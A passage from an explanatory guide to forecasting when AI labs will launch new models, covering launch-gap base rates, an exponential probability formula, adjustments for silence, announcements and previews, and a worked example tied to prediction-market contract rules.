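It also helps to wait and see whether a price move lasts. The GPT-6 contract's fall on 2 September 2026 reversed within hours, and nobody has shown that insiders caused either move. A forecaster who starts from the market price should not raise the estimate again after a jump, since that would count the same evidence twice. A forecaster who starts from a base rate can reasonably move part of the way towards the new price, and further if trading was heavy and the price on the other exchange moved too.

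A flat market price is weak evidence that no launch is coming. Few employees may know the date, and those who know it now risk their jobs and possibly prosecution if they bet on it. If the crackdown works, more launches will happen without the price moving first.

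## Calculating the chance of a launch in a given window

A forecaster can estimate the chance of a launch without a market price by starting with how often the lab launches models and adjusting for what it has said about the next one. If a lab launches a flagship every 60 days on average, the chance of a launch in the next 14 days is about 21%. If the lab announces 40% of its launches at least two weeks ahead and has not announced the next one, the chance falls to 13%. For a model that has just entered a restricted preview, the chance is about 67%, based on only six models.

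### How far apart launches are

Published estimates of the average gap between one lab's launches range from four days to three months, mostly because the logs use different criteria for what counts as a model.

Segreto's *The Release Clock* (2026) counts 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven labs between March 2023 and July 2026, including point releases such as GPT-5.5. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts only major versions and gives a yearly rate for each lab, which the table converts into days. The third row uses the 28 flagship launches counted earlier.

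| Log | Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | All labs in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto | 2026 to mid-July | 29 days | 35 days | Not given | 8 days (seven labs) |
| SwiftAlerts | Year to June 2026 | 61 days | 73 days | 91 days | 21 days (five labs) |
| The 28 flagships | Aug 2025 to Nov 2026 | 46 days | 67 days | 46 days | 17 days (three labs) |
| *AI Model Release Tracker* | 180 days to early Nov 2026 | 9 days | 4 days | 10 days | Not comparable |

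Segreto and SwiftAlerts are the better guides because both publish their counting rules, but neither log is perfect. SwiftAlerts excludes point releases, yet it lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as examples of models it counts. Segreto writes that Meta had shipped no frontier language model since April 2025, but Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as a frontier launch in July 2026.

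The *AI Model Release Tracker* shows much shorter gaps because it lists variants separately. Each Claude model since July 2026 appears twice, once in its ordinary form and once in a "batch" form for jobs that can wait. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list eight models between 28 May and 7 October, or one every 19 days, compared with one every nine days in the tracker.

Other logs contain duplicates too. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra's arrival in the API twice, on 17 and 18 November. Google's developer log (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a preview in March and again as generally available in May. Anyone who counts each entry as a launch will overestimate how often the labs launch models.

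A reasonable choice about which models to count can change the average gap between launches more than any duplicate entry. Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026 and its next top-end model, Gemini 4 Argon, 236 days later. If the four Flash models launched in between also count as flagships, the average gap over the same period is 47 days.

Combining labs shortens the gap between launches further. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google launched flagships 46, 67 and 46 days apart, but the three together launched one every 17 days. A forecaster can calculate the combined gap by adding up the labs' launches per day (1/46 + 1/67 + 1/46 is about 0.058) and dividing 1 by the total. Segreto warns that much of the industry's apparent acceleration comes from this effect, because more labs now compete. The industry-wide gap therefore doesn't help forecast a single lab's launches.

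Individual labs have also sped up. By Segreto's count, Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. Segreto doubts that the gaps will keep shrinking at the same rate, because part of the speedup came from a one-time switch to releasing small improvements as they were finished instead of saving everything for a yearly flagship.

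Broader counts show much less acceleration in 2026. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report, counts 84 releases from ten labs in 2025 and a pace of about 94 a year in the first seven months of 2026. Tunguz (2026), in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, finds about 20 models a month from major labs since November 2025, with no upward trend. Both counts include many minor models, so flagship releases could still be speeding up. A forecaster should probably use the lab's own gap between releases over the past year or so and not assume that it will keep halving.

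Questions about a new best model need a different gap. Keenable reports an average of 28 days between models that took the lead on one index, as of July 2026. Tunguz finds a median of about three and a half months between large jumps in the best score on another index.

It is safest to count past launches by the rules of the question being forecast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* counts "named releases", meaning mainline numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. That definition would suit many contracts on flagship models. Mantic reproduces the rules for a question on which months will see a new model from the same three companies, and these exclude specialised coding models. Under those rules, GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI added to its API in February 2026, should not go into the base rate. An anonymous test model counts only from the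 month in which a company claims it.

### The base-rate formula

Let g be the average gap between launches in days, and w the length of the forecast window in days. P, the chance of at least one launch in the window, is then:

P = 1 − exp(−w/g)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With g = 60 and w = 14, w/g is 0.233, so the chance of no launch is exp(−0.233), or 0.79, and the chance of at least one is 21%.

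A lab that launches every 60 days on average has about a 1 in 60 chance of launching on any given day, and a 59 in 60 chance of not launching. The chance of 14 days in a row without a launch is 59/60 to the 14th power, or 79%. The exponential formula gives almost the same answer and also works for parts of a day.

Dividing w by g would give 23%, which is close enough for a short window. For a 60-day window, though, division gives 100%, while the formula gives 63%. Division overstates the chance because some 60-day periods contain two or three launches and others contain none.

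| Average gap | 7-day window | 14-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21% | 37% | 63% |
| 60 days | 11% | 21% | 39% |
| 90 days | 7% | 14% | 28% |

The result depends more on the choice of launch log than on the arithmetic. The chance of an OpenAI launch within 14 days is 17% using SwiftAlerts' gap between launches, 19% using the 28 flagships, 33% using Segreto's gap and 97% using the tracker's. The 97% is roughly the chance that a new entry appears in a catalogue, which few contracts cover.

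Even with an agreed definition, the estimate is very uncertain because there are so few launches. OpenAI's eight flagship launches give seven gaps, which average 67 days. If launches come at a constant rate, the 95% interval for the true average runs from 36 to 166 days, so the chance of a launch in a given 14-day window could be anywhere from 8% to 32%. For Anthropic, ten gaps give a chance of 26%, with an interval from 14% to 40%.

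### Testing the constant-rate assumption

The formula assumes that a launch is equally likely on every day. Under this assumption, a lab that launched a flagship yesterday is as likely to launch another tomorrow as a lab that has launched nothing for three months. That seems implausible, since a lab needs time to train a better model and has little reason to make its newest one look outdated.

The 28 flagships from the three labs provide a rough test, with 25 gaps between one flagship and the same lab's next. These gaps now use launch dates of 28 May for Opus 4.8, from Anthropic's notes, and 9 November for Fable 5.2, from Releasebot's *Claude Developer Platform Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

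| 14-day window | Chance at a constant rate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Starts just after a flagship launch | 24% | 2 of 25 (8%, interval 2% to 25%) |
| Starts once the lab's average gap has passed | 24% | 5 of 12 (42%, interval 19% to 68%) |

The constant-rate formula seems to give too high a chance just after a launch and too low a chance once a lab is overdue. The numbers are small and chance could explain much of the difference, but both results fit common sense. OpenAI never launched two of these flagships less than 29 days apart. For the chance of another flagship in the first fortnight after a launch, 8% is probably a better estimate than 24%.

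The tracker lists "quiet streaks worth watching", on the theory that announcements tend to come when a lab has been silent for longer than usual. The table gives that theory some support for flagships, but the list is a poor guide. It shows one OpenAI entry as quiet for 56 days against a usual gap of zero days, because four shortcut names for OpenAI's models entered the catalogue on the same day.

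A lab that hasn't launched anything for three months is probably close to finishing something, but a promised model that is three months late may have failed, as Gemini 3.5 Pro did.

The pattern is different when the forecast includes smaller models, because labs often release a family in stages. Anthropic released its three 5.5 models within 15 days, and OpenAI followed GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. The estimated chance of "any new model" should therefore rise after the first member of a family appears, at least if the lab still has other sizes to update.

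Launches by different labs also seem to come in bunches, which chance alone could explain. Artificial Analysis counted four frontier launches by four labs in eight days in July 2026. If launches are random and the industry averages one every eight days, the rate Segreto found, the chance of four or more in a given eight-day period is about 2%. Half a year contains 23 such periods, so the chance that at least one of them has four or more launches is about 36%. It is higher still if the eight days can start on any date.

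The 28 flagships from the three labs combined give a similar result. Ten of the 27 gaps between consecutive launches were a week or less, and a constant rate would produce about nine. Labs may sometimes time a launch to answer a rival, but too rarely to show up in the totals. The constant-rate formula therefore works reasonably well for the three labs combined, though it works poorly for a single lab just after its own launch.

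Scheduled events are a clearer exception. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash at its developer conference in May 2026, and a forecast based only on the average gap between launches would not reflect a conference next week. One way to include the event is to estimate the chance of a launch there separately. Suppose the ordinary chance of a launch in the next 14 days is 21% and the forecaster puts the chance of a launch at the event at 50%. The chance of no launch is then 0.79 × 0.50, or about 40%, so the forecast is about 60%. The 50% is an assumption, and the forecaster would have to base it on what the lab did at earlier conferences.

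Holidays could make a launch less likely. None of the three labs launched a flagship between 11 December 2025 and 5 February 2026, the longest gap in the combined list. A forecaster could reasonably lower the chance of a launch in late December a little. But this was only one winter, and if launches came at a constant rate, a list of this length would still contain a gap that long about two times in three. Google also released a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December, which isn't in the flagship list but would satisfy many contracts.

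Averages can also go out of date. Constellation Research wrote on 3 September 2026 that OpenAI's pace had fallen behind its rivals'. By 26 October, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and four smaller numbered models.

### What silence is worth

A lab's silence lowers the forecast because it rules out some of the ways a launch could happen. Let s be the share of launches that get at least w days' notice. If the lab has given no notice, a launch in the next w days can only be one of the others, which make up 1 − s of the total. The formula becomes:

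P = 1 − exp(−(1 − s)w/g)

Suppose 40% of launches get at least 14 days' notice. For a lab that has given no notice, the launch rate over the next 14 days is then 60% of what it would otherwise be. If the average gap between launches is 60 days (g = 60), the chance of a launch in that window falls from 21% to 13%.

The 40% is an assumption because the true share is unknown. At least three of the 28 flagships had about two weeks' notice or more. If those were the only ones, s would be 11% and silence would lower the forecast only to 19%. If s were 80%, the forecast would be 5%.

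The adjustment doesn't account for shorter notice periods. If a lab gives five days' notice of a launch and hasn't announced anything yet, the launch can't happen in the next five days, but it could still happen on day ten. The true chance is therefore slightly lower than the formula gives, and a forecaster who knew the full distribution of notice periods could correct for this.

The forecaster must also use the same definition of notice that was used to estimate s. If that definition includes passing remarks in interviews, the forecaster has to check interviews before concluding that a lab has been silent. Someone who checks only the company's blog could apply the full discount to a model that the chief executive mentioned on a podcast last week.

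### Models that may never launch

Once a lab has announced a model, the average gap between launches matters less. The forecaster now needs to estimate how likely the model is to launch at all and how long announced models usually take to launch.

Let q be the chance that the announced model ever launches. Let t be the number of days since the announcement, and F(t) the share of eventual launches that come within t days. If the model hasn't launched after t days, the chance that it launches in the next w days is:

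P = q[F(t + w) − F(t)] / [1 − qF(t)]

The numerator is the chance, estimated on the day of the announcement, of a launch between day t and day t + w. The denominator is the chance of no launch by day t. Dividing by it excludes the cases in which the model would already have launched.

Suppose labs announce 100 models and 80 eventually launch, so q is 0.8. Suppose also that the delays for those 80 average 30 days and follow the same exponential pattern as before, so F(t) = 1 − exp(−t/30). About 30 of the 100 models launch in the first 14 days, so the opening forecast is 30%.

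By day 60, about 69 have launched and 31 have not. Of those 31, 20 will never launch and 11 will launch later. About four of the 11 launch in the next 14 days, so a model that hasn't launched by day 60 has about a 13% chance (4 out of 31) of launching in that window.

| Days since the announcement without a launch | Chance of launch in the next 14 days | Chance of ever launching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 80% |
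| 14 | 27% | 71% |
| 30 | 22% | 60% |
| 60 | 13% | 35% |
| 90 | 6% | 17% |

Each week of delay would make a launch in the following week more likely only if every announced model launched by some final date. People often assume that delay has this effect anyway.

Prices for Gemini 3.5 Pro look too high by this method. Kalshi's price of about 47%, probably from July 2026, covered at most the period from 1 July to 16 August. With the same q and average delay, and counting from Google's promise on 19 May, the formula gives 38% for that window and 31% for a window from 1 July to 1 August. These inputs are only illustrative, so the comparison doesn't prove that traders were wrong.

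The results depend heavily on q and on the average delay, and there is little evidence about either. For example, the record of restricted previews is consistent with a q anywhere from 30% to 90%. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the results.

| Inputs | 14-day chance at the start | 14-day chance after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.8, average delay 30 days | 30% | 13% |
| q = 0.3, average delay 30 days | 11% | 2% |
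| q = 0.9, average delay 30 days | 34% | 20% |
| q = 0.8, average delay 15 days | 49% | 4% |
| q = 0.8, average delay 60 days | 17% | 12% |

When delays are usually short, the chance of a launch in a given window is higher at first but lower later than when delays are usually long. If most models launch within a couple of weeks, a model that still hasn't launched after two months has probably run into serious trouble. If delays of several months are common, the same wait is much weaker evidence of trouble.

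### When there are almost no past cases

Dividing successes by attempts gives a poor estimate of the chance of success when there have been very few attempts. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* uses the example of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that can do most of what people can. Nobody has built one, so counting each past year as a failed attempt gives a zero chance for next year, which is clearly too confident.

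A common correction is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With k successes in n attempts, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Three models with measurable promised windows missed them, and none of the three launched in the following 14 days. The raw rate of launch in those 14 days is therefore zero, while Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or one in five.

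The rule is only a starting point. Its two imaginary cases, which amount to assuming that success and failure are equally likely before any evidence comes in, count for nearly as much as the three real ones. That assumption is more reasonable for a question such as whether a lab will keep a promise than for a launch on one particular day, where it makes little sense because such a launch is unlikely from the start.

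### One model from silence to launch

Suppose a lab launches a flagship model every 60 days on average and is working on a new one, Model X. Every forecast below covers the next 14 days. The dates are invented, and the probabilities come from earlier figures except where marked as assumptions.

On 10 February, several weeks after its last flagship launch, the lab has said nothing about the next one. Assuming that 40% of launches get at least two weeks' notice, the forecast chance of a launch in the window is 13%. The 60-day average gap between launches is based on only eight past gaps, so the interval runs from 6% to 22%. Letting the share of launches with notice also vary from 10% to 80% would widen the interval to between 2% and 32%.

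On 10 March, the lab promises to launch the model "next month". This makes an eventual launch much more likely but lowers the forecast for the next 14 days, because that window closes on 24 March and the lab has indicated an April launch. A forecast of 2% allows for an early launch. That figure is a judgement, since the recorded promises don't show how often labs launch early.

**The promised month begins on 1 April.** Labs kept 63% of the promises with measurable windows. Only one of those promises was worded "next month", which is too few to justify a separate rate. Assuming an on-time launch is equally likely on any day of April, the chance of a launch in a window covering 14 of the month's 30 days is 0.63 × 14/30, or 29%. The interval for the share of promises kept is 31% to 86%, which gives forecasts from 14% to 40%.

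By 15 April, with no launch and no further news, the forecast would have risen to 41%, because any on-time launch must now come in the second half of the month. The formula is the same as for announced models, with the chance of keeping the promise in place of q. Once April ends without a launch, the promised window has closed and the forecast should drop sharply, perhaps to the one in five from Laplace's rule.

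On the morning of 15 April, the lab gives selected organisations a restricted preview of Model X without saying who will get it next. Four of the six comparable models launched within about two weeks of this stage, so the forecast chance of a launch is 67%, with an interval from 30% to 90%.

This forecast is very sensitive to the length of the window. The four waits were 1, 13, 13 and about 14 days. If the contract had allowed only 12 days, only one of the six models would have launched in time, and the forecast would be 17%. Fitting an exponential curve to these waits would hide this sensitivity, so a forecaster with so few cases should look at the individual waits.

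The preview and the earlier promise are also not independent evidence. A lab that intends to launch in April will often start a preview that month, so both reflect the same plan. Forecasters should therefore replace the previous forecast with one based on the preview record, or move it strongly in that direction.

On 25 April, the lab says that paying subscribers will get the model "in the coming days". Only Astra had a comparable promise on record, and it launched a day later. For one success in one attempt, Laplace's rule gives 67%, which seems too low because the lab has named the next group of users and the window is two weeks long. A forecast of 90% is a judgement, and anything from 67% to 98% would be defensible.

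| Date | News | 14-day forecast | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | None | 13% | 2% to 32% |
| 10 March | "Next month" | 2% | 0% to 5% |
| 1 April | Promised month begins | 29% | 14% to 40% |
| 15 April | Restricted preview | 67% | 30% to 90% |
| 25 April | "In the coming days" | 90% | 67% to 98% |

If 14 days then pass without a launch, the forecaster should be much less confident that the model will ever launch. Suppose they had given Model X a 95% chance of launching eventually and expected 95% of such launches to come within 14 days. The chance that it ever launches is now (0.95 × 0.05) / (1 − 0.95 × 0.95), or about 49%. The chance falls this far because a model that was ready should have come out by then.

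### Allowing for the resolution rules

The forecasts for Model X cover only whether it launches, but a contract may also require a qualifying name and type of access. The chance that such a contract pays out is the product of three probabilities: that the model launches in time, that its name qualifies if it does, and that the type of access qualifies if both of those conditions are met.

Suppose a launch has a 90% chance of happening, the model's name has a 90% chance of qualifying under the contract, and the type of access has a 95% chance of qualifying. Multiplying these gives the contract a 77% chance of paying out. A trader who buys at 85 cents because the launch looks 90% likely is paying too much.

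An error about a model's name can be too large for any improvement in the launch-date estimate to offset. Traders put the chance that Astra would be named GPT-6 at 89%, while the AI panel assembled by Hari put it at roughly 39%. If the panel's figure replaced the 90% in the Model X example, the contract would have only a 33% chance of paying out.

Access is easy to count twice. The 67% for restricted previews already refers to launches that the general public could use, so it needs no further reduction for the risk that the model stays restricted. The access factor should cover only differences between a launch and the contract's wording, such as a clause that excludes open betas. If a contract accepts any public release under any name, both factors are close to 1 and the launch forecast needs no adjustment.
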